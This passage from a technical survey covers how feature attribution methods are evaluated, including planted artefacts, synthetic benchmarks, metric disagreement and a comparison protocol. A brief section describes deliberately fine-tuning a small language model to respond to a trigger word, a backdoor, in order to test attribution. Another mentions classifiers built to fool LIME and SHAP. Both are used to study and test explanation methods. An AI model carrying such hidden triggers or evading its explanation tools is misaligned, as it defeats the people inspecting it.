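- A short addition is one word, such as "terrible" or "excellent", at the beginning or end of the text.
- A long addition is a sentence, such as "Not worth the money!"
- A replacement swaps common words and punctuation throughout the text. For example, "a", "an" and "the" all become "a" for one label and "the" for the other. This affects about 27% of the words.

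In the symmetric version, both labels get planted words. In the asymmetric version, only one does. The table shows precision when $k$ equals the number of planted words:

| Method | Short, symmetric | Short, asymmetric | Long, symmetric | Long, asymmetric | Replacement, symmetric | Replacement, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
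| SHAP | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Four methods nearly always ranked a short addition first. The gradient did so in only half of the asymmetric texts, but in the rest it usually ranked the planted word close to the top. The planted word's average rank, divided by the length of the text, was 0.08 for the gradient, close to the best possible value of 0.06. Integrated gradients had better precision but an average of 0.21, or about fourth place in a 20-word text.

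All the methods did much worse on replacements. This may be partly due to the model rather than the attributions. Each kind of replacement predicts the label by itself, so an accurate model could use only the punctuation and ignore "a" and "the". A correct attribution would then miss many of the planted words. Planting one kind of replacement at a time would show how much of the error this explains.

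### Why removal metrics can disagree with a planted answer

Beam search, which looks for the ranking with the best removal scores, did best on asymmetric long additions but not on symmetric ones. Zhou and Shah attribute the difference to what a review looks like once its planted sentence is removed. In the asymmetric version, it looks just like a review with the other label, so the prediction flips. In the symmetric version, every training review has a planted sentence, so a review without one resembles neither class. The model's response to it is arbitrary and can mislead a search that relies on it.

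Replacements have the same problem. Changing "the" to "a" would add evidence for the other label, but deleting "the" only removes one of many clues. This is probably why occlusion, which deletes one word at a time, has the lowest precision of the real methods there.

The disagreement also affects how methods compare. On ordinary film reviews, the gradient had much worse comprehensiveness than integrated gradients, but on long additions it had better precision in both versions. Neither result is wrong, because comprehensiveness measures how the prediction changes when words are removed, while the planted test measures whether an attribution finds the words that carried the label during training.

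Planted words can't test every prediction. In the asymmetric version, Zhou and Shah had to leave out the unaltered reviews, because the model classifies them by the absence of a planted word, which leaves nothing to highlight.

### Planted artefacts in photos, and decoys

Zhou and colleagues planted five kinds of artefact in bird photos: blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, noise and a watermark. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks with random labels, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. A network this accurate must rely almost entirely on the artefact, so the altered region should get nearly all the attribution.

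None of the five methods tested consistently did this. SHAP was the best, with 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the photo on average, so a random map would have scored 40%. The share of attribution inside these regions usually did not rise clearly during training, even as the networks became more accurate and so more dependent on the artefact. The methods were also better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was missing.

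In a test on beer reviews, articles ("a" or "the") were the only clue to the label. A recurrent network with attention reached 97% accuracy, but the articles received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

A harder version adds decoys. The articles in one half of each review carry the label, while those in the other half, the decoys, are all set to a randomly chosen article. Attention sometimes gave more weight to the decoys. Networks trained to select their own keywords before classifying had chosen almost perfectly without decoys, but here one picked some decoys and missed useful articles. Decoys are worth including because they catch methods that respond to how a feature looks instead of what the model does with it.

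### Object boxes and grids of photos

Many image benchmarks use the object's outline as the correct answer. In the pointing game, an attribution scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box that people drew around the object. A hit is evidence only of plausibility, because the network may not use the object. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, point out that networks also rely on context, as the wolf classifier did with snow.

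The grid pointing game replaces the box with a whole photo. The evaluator arranges four photos of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid, explains one of the classes, and measures the share of positive attribution in that class's photo:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{photo } i} \phi_p^+}{\sum_{p \in \text{grid}} \phi_p^+}$$

Here $\phi_p^+$ is the score of pixel $p$, with negative scores set to zero. A perfect map gets 1 and a uniform map gets 0.25. Context no longer causes errors, since the snow is in the same photo as the animal. The evaluator also uses only photos that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence, so that one photo is unlikely to contain evidence for another's class.

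The metric can still penalise a faithful map. In an example from Rao and colleagues, a grid contains dogs of two breeds, and features of one dog raise the logit for the other's breed. A faithful map has to highlight both dogs, which lowers its score.

Their alternative, DiFull, changes the network. Each photo goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier, so pixels in the other three photos cannot affect its score, and any attribution to them must be wrong. They also place a second photo of the explained class in the opposite corner, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling that class. But DiFull shows only which pixels cannot matter, so a map that covers the right photo with random dots would get a perfect score.

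The choice of layer also affects scores here. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network, which is easier than explaining all of it. When Rao and colleagues applied the methods to the same layer, the differences between some of them essentially disappeared. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) found generally poorer scores with grids of nine photos than with grids of four, but a uniform map's score also drops, from 0.25 to 0.11.

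### Synthetic birds

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) generates images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and its program can draw any bird without one of these parts. The training images include birds with missing parts, labelled with every species they could still belong to. Removing a part therefore doesn't produce an out-of-distribution input.

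If only one bird species has a particular beak and tail, those two parts are enough to identify it. A network that classifies nearly all the birds correctly must use at least one sufficient set of parts like this, but nobody knows in advance which one. An explanation is therefore scored against the sufficient set it matches best.

Hesse and colleagues measure the importance of each part by removing it and recording how far the class logit falls. They then correlate these drops with the attribution inside each part. This is deletion rank correlation with parts instead of words, so it also favours occlusion and underrates redundant parts. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the measure treats each part as if it acted alone, but reply that attribution maps do the same.

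One evaluation covered 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Among the methods that work with any network, integrated gradients had the best average. All the methods ranked the parts poorly, even when they found the right ones. LIME, for instance, identified the relevant parts about as well as integrated gradients but gave them less meaningful scores. The order of the methods also changed between networks, so a test on a single network isn't enough to choose a method.

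### Models with a known mechanism

The strongest guarantee comes from setting a network's weights by hand. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs artificial datasets with small networks that have hand-set weights. Each network tests one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test checks one function of a program.

In one network, some features can cancel the effect of others. When two features cancel, the gradient inside the network drops to zero, and gradient-based methods give both features a score of zero. These methods did badly, with a mean squared error of 0.175, compared with 0.055 for a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression, had an error of 0.470. KernelSHAP and the sampling method should converge on the same values, so much of the gap between them probably comes from the estimation and not from Shapley values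 themselves.

Another network has features that add the same amount to every logit, like the brightness in the earlier example, and so never affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a baseline input, should assign these features no importance. The version in Captum, a widely used software library, had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the library applied to probabilities instead of logits. When the step was applied to logits, the error was 0. If the test had used a natural dataset, researchers would probably have attributed the fault to DeepLIFT itself instead of Captum's implementation.

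Even with known weights, the correct scores depend on the baseline, which Lee and colleagues usually set to zero.

The image and text tests use trained models, which weakens the guarantee that the model relies on the planted features. The images show shapes on textured backgrounds. When the background carried no information about the class, a convolutional network's attribution maps had about 95% of their attribution inside the shape, compared with only about 70% for a vision transformer. The transformer classified 82% of images correctly and may have been using the background, so the test doesn't show whether the maps or the model were at fault.

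For text, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from 2024, to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. They also trained a second version that responds more reliably but is worse at other tasks. The scores reflect how much of the attribution falls on the trigger word, with 1 the best:

| Method | Ordinary version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.078 | 1.000 |
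| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order on both models, but occlusion is nearly useless on one and perfect on the other. An evaluator who plants a trigger should therefore report how reliably the model responds to it. The test also suits occlusion, because deleting the trigger stops the response.

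### The objection to ideal explanations

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, object to any comparison of explanations with an ideal one. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons. An evaluator who uses one ideal explanation per input expects the same explanation for every model in the set, and so penalizes a method that reveals how the models differ.

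A strong objection to object boxes is that they stay the same whichever network is being explained. Rawal and colleagues extend this objection to linear models, where the weights can serve as the answer. In their example, one model has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and another has 0.5 and 0.3. Metrics that compare only ranks and signs give any explanation the same score for both. But that is a weakness of those metrics, since the squared error in *XAI-Units* would distinguish the two models.

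The objection largely doesn't apply to planted cases. Once the labels are random, a model can't be accurate without the planted feature, so all accurate models must share that part of their reasoning. This argument is weaker when several planted features are redundant, because two accurate models trained on the replacement data could use different words, and scoring both against a single answer would hide the difference.

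Rawal and colleagues propose a metric without an ideal explanation, called AXE, for tables of data:

1. For each row, take the $n$ features with the largest scores, positive or negative.
2. Find the $k$ rows that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the row from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Report how often this prediction is correct.

One test of AXE used classifiers that discriminate by race or gender but behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so that those methods attribute the predictions to a harmless feature. In all ten cases, AXE scored the correct explanation higher (0.955 to 1.000) than the misleading ones (0.680 to 0.765). Two metrics based on changing the features failed, one in three cases and the other in seven. This is good evidence for AXE, and it depends on planted ground truth, since the researchers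 knew which explanation was correct only because the classifiers had been built to discriminate.

AXE also has a weakness close to the original objection, because it rewards features that *predict* the output, whether or not the model uses them. It uses only the model's predictions on the dataset, so any explanation gets the same score for two models that agree on every row, even if one relies on income and the other on a postcode that divides people the same way. AXE is also hard to apply to photos or text, where a single pixel or word position rarely means the same thing in two inputs.

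### Human rationales and keywords

A rationale, the passage that people marked as the reason for a label, is the text counterpart of an object box. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) classify agreement with rationales as plausibility and measure it separately from faithfulness. On film reviews, SHAP agreed best with the rationales, while DeepLIFT had the best faithfulness scores overall. DeepLIFT's lead is less certain than SHAP's because the faithfulness scores include soft sufficiency, which Huang and Chan found to favour attributions whose scores are generally high.

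Hsieh and colleagues collected their own keywords to test Greedy-AS, their search for features that easily flip a prediction. Thirty people with a background in computer science read sentences from a set of 30 and marked five to seven keywords for the correct topic of each. The words that people marked most often became the answer:

| Method | Precision of the top word | Precision of the top five words |
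|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Expected gradients | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| SHAP | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Occlusion | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Anchors | 0.93 | not tested |
| Random | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The differences at the top are small, with Anchors beating Greedy-AS on the first word by 28 sentences to 25. Hsieh and colleagues take the result as extra evidence that Greedy-AS finds the features responsible for the prediction, if people can pick out those features. But the participants marked words for the correct topic without studying the classifier, which often got the topic wrong. The study shows that Greedy-AS's keywords make sense to people.

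### Whether highlights help people predict or correct a model

A more practical test gives people a job to do with the explanation. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, designed three:

- **Choosing a model.** People see the same text with highlights from two classifiers, one clearly less accurate, and say which is more reasonable.
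- **Guessing the prediction.** They see only the top three words or phrases and guess which class a confident classifier predicted.
- **Correcting the model.** They see an uncertain prediction, its probabilities, and the top three pieces of evidence for and against it, but not the text. They then guess the true class.

A confident correct answer scores 1 and a hesitant one 0.5, with the same values negative for wrong answers. The classifiers were small convolutional networks for Amazon reviews and for abstracts of scientific papers, and they had misclassified half of the texts in each task. In total, 488 people took part. The average scores were:

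| Task and texts | Random words | LIME | Relevance propagation, phrases | Grad-CAM for text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing, reviews | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Choosing, abstracts | −0.11 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Guessing, reviews | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Guessing, abstracts | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Correcting, reviews | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Correcting, abstracts | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

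Highlights helped people guess what a classifier had predicted, but hardly helped them see when it was wrong. On uncertain reviews, people who saw random words highlighted scored 0.53 when the classifier was right and −0.43 when it was wrong, compared with 0.50 and −0.45 with LIME highlights. They seem to have followed the displayed prediction regardless of the highlights.

The method that worked best in the guessing task wasn't the best for correcting predictions. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that LIME highlights convincing words both for and against a prediction, which leaves people undecided, while relevance propagation highlights unconvincing evidence for a wrong prediction, so the evidence against it stands out. In the guessing task, showing phrases instead of single words raised relevance propagation's score from 0.13 to 0.26 on reviews and from 0.26 to 0.44 on abstracts.

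A method that just picks words typical of the predicted label, like the one EVAL-X failed to flag, would do very well on the guessing task, so success there doesn't establish faithfulness. The correcting task is harder to pass this way. However, these results are for small networks from 2019, and people may use explanations of current language models differently.

Newer user studies don't always address the question. In 2025, Dhaini and colleagues asked 20 people to rate their software for ease of use and satisfaction. The average ratings were above 3 out of 5 on every criterion, but the participants did not have to predict or correct a classifier.

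*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) also proves a limit on what people can predict from highlights. In general, a positive score does not imply that increasing the feature will increase the output, even for methods whose scores add up to the total change in output from a baseline. For example, the model $f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ has only one feature. Between a baseline of $x = 0$ and an input of $x = 1$, the output rises from 0 to 1, so such a method must give the feature a score of 1. Yet increasing the feature from 1 to 1.5 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

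## Choosing among metrics that disagree and reporting the result

Two correctly computed metrics can disagree about which of two explanations is better. In the three-word review, the order S, G, F has better comprehensiveness than G, S, F (0.2300 against 0.2275, higher is better) but worse sufficiency (0.1475 against 0.1425, lower is better). The model is a table of eight numbers, so sampling noise cannot explain the disagreement, and choosing between the two orders requires choosing a metric first.

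*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications on metrics for all types of explanation, sorted the metrics into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use.

### Rank non-equivalence

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model and input, there are two explanations that the metrics rank in opposite orders, with no ties. If $e \succ_F e'$ means that metric $F$ scores $e$ as more faithful than $e'$, the condition for metrics $F$ and $F'$ is

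$$e \succ_F e' \quad \text{and} \quad e' \succ_{F'} e$$

The three-word review proves this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues add infidelity, using a model with four features whose score is 20 when all four are present. Infidelity here removes one feature at a time, and the other two metrics use the top two features:

| Attribution scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower) | Comprehensiveness (higher) |
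|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different attribution first. The model isn't a strange one, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

A single reversal on an invented model is enough to satisfy the definition. Such a reversal shows that two metrics can disagree, but not that they often do on real networks.

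### Three components of a metric

To find where metrics differ, Shanklin and colleagues split each one into three components. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model. The assessment rule specifies which response counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation combines the results into one number. Seven of their eight examples look like this:

| Metric | Comparisons | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
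|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes to the input | the attribution predicts the change in score | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random feature sets of one size, replaced | larger attribution sums go with larger drops | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | top features removed | the score falls | mean |
| Prediction gap on important features | noise added to the top features | the score changes in either direction | mean |
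| Sufficiency | only top features kept | the score stays high | mean |
| Insertion | top features restored, step by step | the score is high | mean |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | noise added to the other features | the score barely changes | mean |

Laying metrics out this way shows choices that aren't clear from their names. Suppose altering a highly ranked feature raises the class score by 0.2. This change worsens the attribution's result on comprehensiveness but improves its result on the prediction gap on important features.

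The scheme covers only tests that alter the input to a fixed model. It excludes ROAR, which retrains the model, and tests that randomise the model's weights or switch off its internal channels.

### Choosing a metric for credit denials

Shanklin and colleagues apply the scheme to the notices in which US lenders tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the denial. In 2022, researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to generate these reasons. Their procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in risk score between the applicant and an approved reference profile among these factors. It then selects the factors with the largest shares as the reasons.

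Choosing factors this way amounts to maximising a metric. To compute it, the evaluator replaces sets of factors with the reference values, then correlates the fall in the risk score with the fraction of the named factors that were in each set. Shanklin and colleagues ask whether the purpose of the notice justifies that metric.

A notice explains why the lender denied credit instead of approving it, which is some reason to choose a reference profile that only just qualifies. The official interpretation of the regulation gives this choice limited support. It accepts comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, but it also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants. The bank's procedure allows a reference that only just qualifies, but its illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

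Factors that interact are harder. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation together raise the risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. A notice with two reasons then depends on the rule:

| Rule for choosing two factors | Factors named | Fall in risk score if the applicant corrects both |
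|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values | delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 |
| Largest effect when corrected alone | history, utilisation | 4 |
| Largest effect when corrected together | delinquency, and either history or utilisation | 7 |

In discussing the first two rules, Shanklin and colleagues point out that the Shapley notice would give an applicant no reason to check a misreported utilisation figure, although correcting it would lower the score by 4. But ranking factors by their separate effects has the same weakness as occlusion. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, neither gets any credit.

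The third rule, comprehensiveness, suits an applicant who will act on the whole notice. The second rule is better for an applicant who can change only one thing. The law doesn't specify which applicant the notice is for, so a lender has to say which rule it used and why.

### How far metrics agree in practice

In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychometrics to metrics for image explanations. According to Gevaert and colleagues' summary of the results, scores depended heavily on whether the evaluator replaced pixels with zeros or noise, and on whether it replaced the most or least important pixels first. The metrics did not seem to measure the same property.

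Gevaert and colleagues extended the study to 14 metrics and eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Most pairs of different metrics had low correlations, but versions of the same metric with different replacement values agreed better. On ImageNet, the correlations between the mean-colour, blur and noise versions were 0.75 to 0.87 for deletion and 0.54 to 0.89 for insertion. They conclude that trying several replacements is largely redundant.

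Picard and colleagues, by contrast, found that the replacement strongly affects which attribution method scores best on deletion, but the two studies measured different things. Gevaert and colleagues correlated scores across images for one attribution method at a time, then averaged over methods. Suppose method A scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three photos with one replacement, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 with another. Method B scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 with the first replacement, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with the second. The correlation between replacements is 1 for each method, but the ranking of the two methods reverses. Evaluators who want to compare methods should therefore still try a second replacement. For the same reason, a low correlation between two metrics doesn't prove that they would choose different methods.

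The study also found that most metrics ranked the methods quite differently from one image to the next, so a handful of images is weak evidence for a ranking. Results also didn't carry over between datasets. DeepSHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT and takes more computation, beat it on 60% to 80% of ImageNet photos for most metrics but lost to it on most MNIST digits.

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 attribution methods on ImageNet and ten medical image datasets. They used a ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT-Base) and CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Five of the methods show how much the winner on ImageNet depends on the metric and the network:

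| Method | ResNet-50: insertion (higher is better) | ResNet-50: deletion (lower) | ResNet-50: infidelity (lower) | ResNet-50: average rank on six metrics (lower) | ViT-Base: average rank (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.081 | 4.50 | 3.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 4.83 | 5.17 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.368 | 0.056 | 0.080 | 3.83 | 8.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.320 | 0.055 | 0.083 | 5.67 | 5.17 |
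| Guided IG | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.082 | 6.33 | 4.33 |

Of the 11 methods on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. Guided IG, a variant of integrated gradients that adapts its path to the gradients, had the best deletion score but ranked seventh on insertion.

Averaging the ranks across the six metrics makes the problem worse, because it puts guided backpropagation first on ResNet-50, even though that method's maps hardly change when the network's weights are random or a different class is being explained. On ViT-Base, guided backpropagation came last. The average also counts one result twice, because two of the metrics, PIC and AIC, have identical values in every row. Counting them once would leave guided backpropagation first on ResNet-50 but move Grad-CAM from second to a tie for third.

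### When several metrics agree

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested 15 methods on three photo datasets and two networks, using nine metrics that covered faithfulness, overlap with the object, and class sensitivity. On ResNet-50, an evaluator using only object overlap would have recommended guided backpropagation, which put its highest-scoring pixel on the object in 84% of photos. But its attribution sums had no correlation with the drops in the class score, and its maps for two classes had a similarity of 0.98 out of 1.

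Kavak and Wachinger's own variant of integrated gradients, which averages over 16 baselines of random noise, did well on all three kinds of metric. It came first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two. So metrics don't have to conflict when one method is good enough.

However, two features of the test helped this method. Kavak and Wachinger replaced removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour, which is close to the average of their noise baselines and far from the black baseline of ordinary integrated gradients. They also gave the method 1,600 gradient steps, while most competing methods had about 100. With a single noise baseline and 100 steps, it still beat expected gradients on deletion (0.127 against 0.174) but not on insertion (0.347 against 0.372).

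### When random attributions win

A random ranking contains no information about the model. If it scores better than a real attribution, either the attribution is bad or the metric rewards something unrelated to faithfulness.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* reports that removing random pixels from ImageNet images initially lowered VGG-16's class score faster than removing Grad-CAM's top pixels. Removing scattered pixels makes an image less like the training data than removing a solid region, which is what Grad-CAM's top pixels form.

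A further experiment separated the effect of the region from the effect of scatter. The evaluators removed pixels at random from within a large set of Grad-CAM's top pixels. The score fell faster than when they followed Grad-CAM's own order or removed pixels at random from the whole image. Grad-CAM had therefore found a region that matters, but pixel flipping also gave better results when the removed pixels were scattered. The original result did not show that Grad-CAM is worse than chance.

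Scatter isn't the only cause. Random scores also won under soft sufficiency, by keeping more words, and under insertion rank correlation.

To find out why a map scores worse than random pixels, the evaluator can also score the map that the same method produced for a different photo. This swapped map is as smooth or as scattered as the real one but isn't based on the photo being tested. If the real map scores better than the swapped map but worse than random pixels, the metric is probably rewarding scatter. If the real map doesn't score better than the swapped one, the method has a problem. This control is slightly too strict for photos with the object in the middle, because a map from another photo will often cover the object by chance.

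Some recent versions of integrated gradients use a generative model to make a separate baseline for each photo. Kavak and Wachinger tested this step by giving each photo another photo's baseline. The deletion score improved in all 12 combinations of dataset, network and generator, so matching the baseline to the photo was not the source of the methods' good deletion scores.

### Measurement error or different questions

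Only some of the disagreement among metrics is measurement error, the kind that would shrink if every metric were a better measure of a single quantity called faithfulness. Gevaert and colleagues found that Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of pixels, gave noisy results on large photos, and that removing whole segments instead made repeated measurements much more consistent. The advantage of scattered pixels in deletion tests is also an error, but more sampling will not remove it.

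Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement arises because the metrics define different quantities, not because some compute them less well. They support this by showing that three components exactly reproduce each metric's ranking. The argument is weaker than it seems, because a metric can compute some quantity exactly and still be a wrong measure of the intended one, just as a thermometer left in the sun can give an exact reading that is not the air temperature.

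Their better argument is that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of scores doesn't come with one. "These five words matter" might mean that the model would lose confidence without them, or that they alone would be enough for its prediction. One claim can be true of a model while the other is false. The three-word review supports this view, because its reversal remains even though every number in the table is exact.

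Both readings are right about some cases, and an evaluator can often tell them apart:

- If the disagreement shrinks with more samples or inputs, it was noise.
- If it disappears or reverses with another replacement value, the altered inputs are the likely cause. Shanklin and colleagues concede that the replacement can be either a source of error or part of the question, depending on the setting.
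- If it survives both changes, the metrics are probably asking different questions, and the evaluator has to choose one.

People may also disagree more fundamentally about what makes an explanation faithful. If someone holds that it must match the model's internal computation, no test of inputs and outputs can settle whether it is faithful. The checks for pathway rerouting are relevant to this disagreement.

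### A protocol for comparing attributions

Gevaert and colleagues propose choosing metrics with a pilot study, partly by how consistently each metric ranks the methods. Consistency alone is a poor guide, because a metric can be consistently wrong. The most consistent metric for their large photos checks whether a map covers an adversarial patch, a pasted pattern that changes the prediction. They acknowledge that a detector of high-contrast regions would probably do well on it. A better starting point is the question that the explanation has to answer:

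1. **State the question and the explained class.** "What would the model miss if it were gone?" calls for deletion or comprehensiveness. "What is enough?" calls for insertion or sufficiency. "Why this class and not that one?" calls for the margin between the two classes.
2. **Fix the settings before looking at results.** These include the model score (logit, probability or margin), the size of a feature, the replacement, the number of steps and the treatment of negative scores. The attribution methods have settings of their own. Sarpong and Commey group these into five choices: what a feature's absence means, the reference, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the quantity that a backward pass conserves.
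3. **Add references at both ends.** A random ranking and a swapped map show what a method can score without information about the prediction. A search-based explanation shows how much better it could have done.
4. **Compare methods input by input.** Subtract one method's score from the other's on each input, then report the mean difference with a confidence interval.
5. **Repeat with a second replacement** that has a different weakness.
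6. **Add one check of each other kind:** a planted feature, a different explained class, and randomised weights. If a search or training process optimised the explanation for the metric, add a rerouting check.
7. **Report failures.** List the excluded inputs, the metrics on which a random ranking won, and the comparisons whose winner changed.

The fourth step matters because scores vary far more between inputs than between methods. Suppose method A beats method B by an average of 0.02 on 400 photos, and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.15. The standard error is $0.15/\sqrt{400} = 0.0075$, so the 95% interval is about 0.005 to 0.035. The advantage is small but probably real. The "±" figures in Kowsar and colleagues' tables can't be used this way, because they give the spread of each method's scores over images. Reporting how often A wins also helps, because a few photos can produce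 a large average difference.

An evaluator who runs 50 tests at the 5% level should expect two or three false positives if no method differs from any other. To limit these, Kavak and Wachinger use the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Confidence intervals apply only to the network and dataset tested, so the conclusion should name both.

Kowsar and colleagues provide an example of the seventh step. Their ResNet-50 assigned every image in two medical datasets to a single class, so PIC and AIC were exactly 0.500 for all 11 methods. They mark these datasets in their tables, which keeps readers from mistaking the result for a genuine tie.

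### Applying the protocol to photos and text

Suppose a developer wants to know which parts of a photo a ResNet50 needs to recognise a dog's breed, and has to choose between Grad-CAM and RISE. Deletion is the main metric because it measures how much the probability of the predicted breed falls when parts of the photo are removed. The developer divides each photo into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and removes the ten that each method ranks highest, filling the gaps with neighbour averages in one run and the mean colour in another. For reference, the developer also removes random patches, patches chosen using swapped maps, and patches found by a beam search for the ten whose removal lowers the probability most.

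The other checks are quicker, except for training a second network on photos with a planted watermark. The developer generates explanations for the closest rival breed and an unrelated class, and keeps only the top ten patches to see whether they are enough for the prediction. If Grad-CAM's patches are usually enough but removing them barely lowers the probability, the rest of the photo must also be enough, which is worth reporting.

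Suppose a company will show five words with each prediction of a BERT sentiment model and has to choose between LIME and integrated gradients. Since readers will see five words, the evaluator measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency only at that length. The evaluator runs the test twice, hiding words with the attention mask in one run and replacing them with the mask token in the other. For each metric, the evaluator compares both methods with five random words and with the best-scoring of 1,000 random sets of five on that metric.

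With only two classes, explaining the opposite class mostly reverses the signs of the attributions, so planting a word in the training texts is a more informative check. The evaluator should report results for positive and negative reviews separately, because an average can hide opposite results. If both methods fall far short of the best random set, the company should consider showing the words found by a search instead.

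### Software

Quantus is a software library that implements many of these metrics. Its developers caution in the *User guidelines* that the metrics' inventors haven't verified the library's versions, and that some differences from the originals are likely because many papers omit code or settings. The choice of perturbation, normalisation and signed or unsigned scores can also change the results. The developers advise including a random explanation as a control and say that no single metric is enough.

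EvalxNLP, the toolkit from Dhaini and colleagues, offers eight attribution methods for text classifiers. It measures complexity, which is how widely an attribution spreads its scores over the words. Integrated gradients had the simplest attributions on film reviews. The toolkit measures faithfulness with soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness, which Dhaini and colleagues consider more accurate than removing whole words. Users should still check how many words each attribution keeps.

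An evaluator can check a library before relying on it by running it on a model small enough to work out by hand. For the three-word review and the order S, G, F, comprehensiveness should be 0.2300. A result of 0.3067 means the software divides by three steps instead of four, and 0.1475 means it removes the least important word first.
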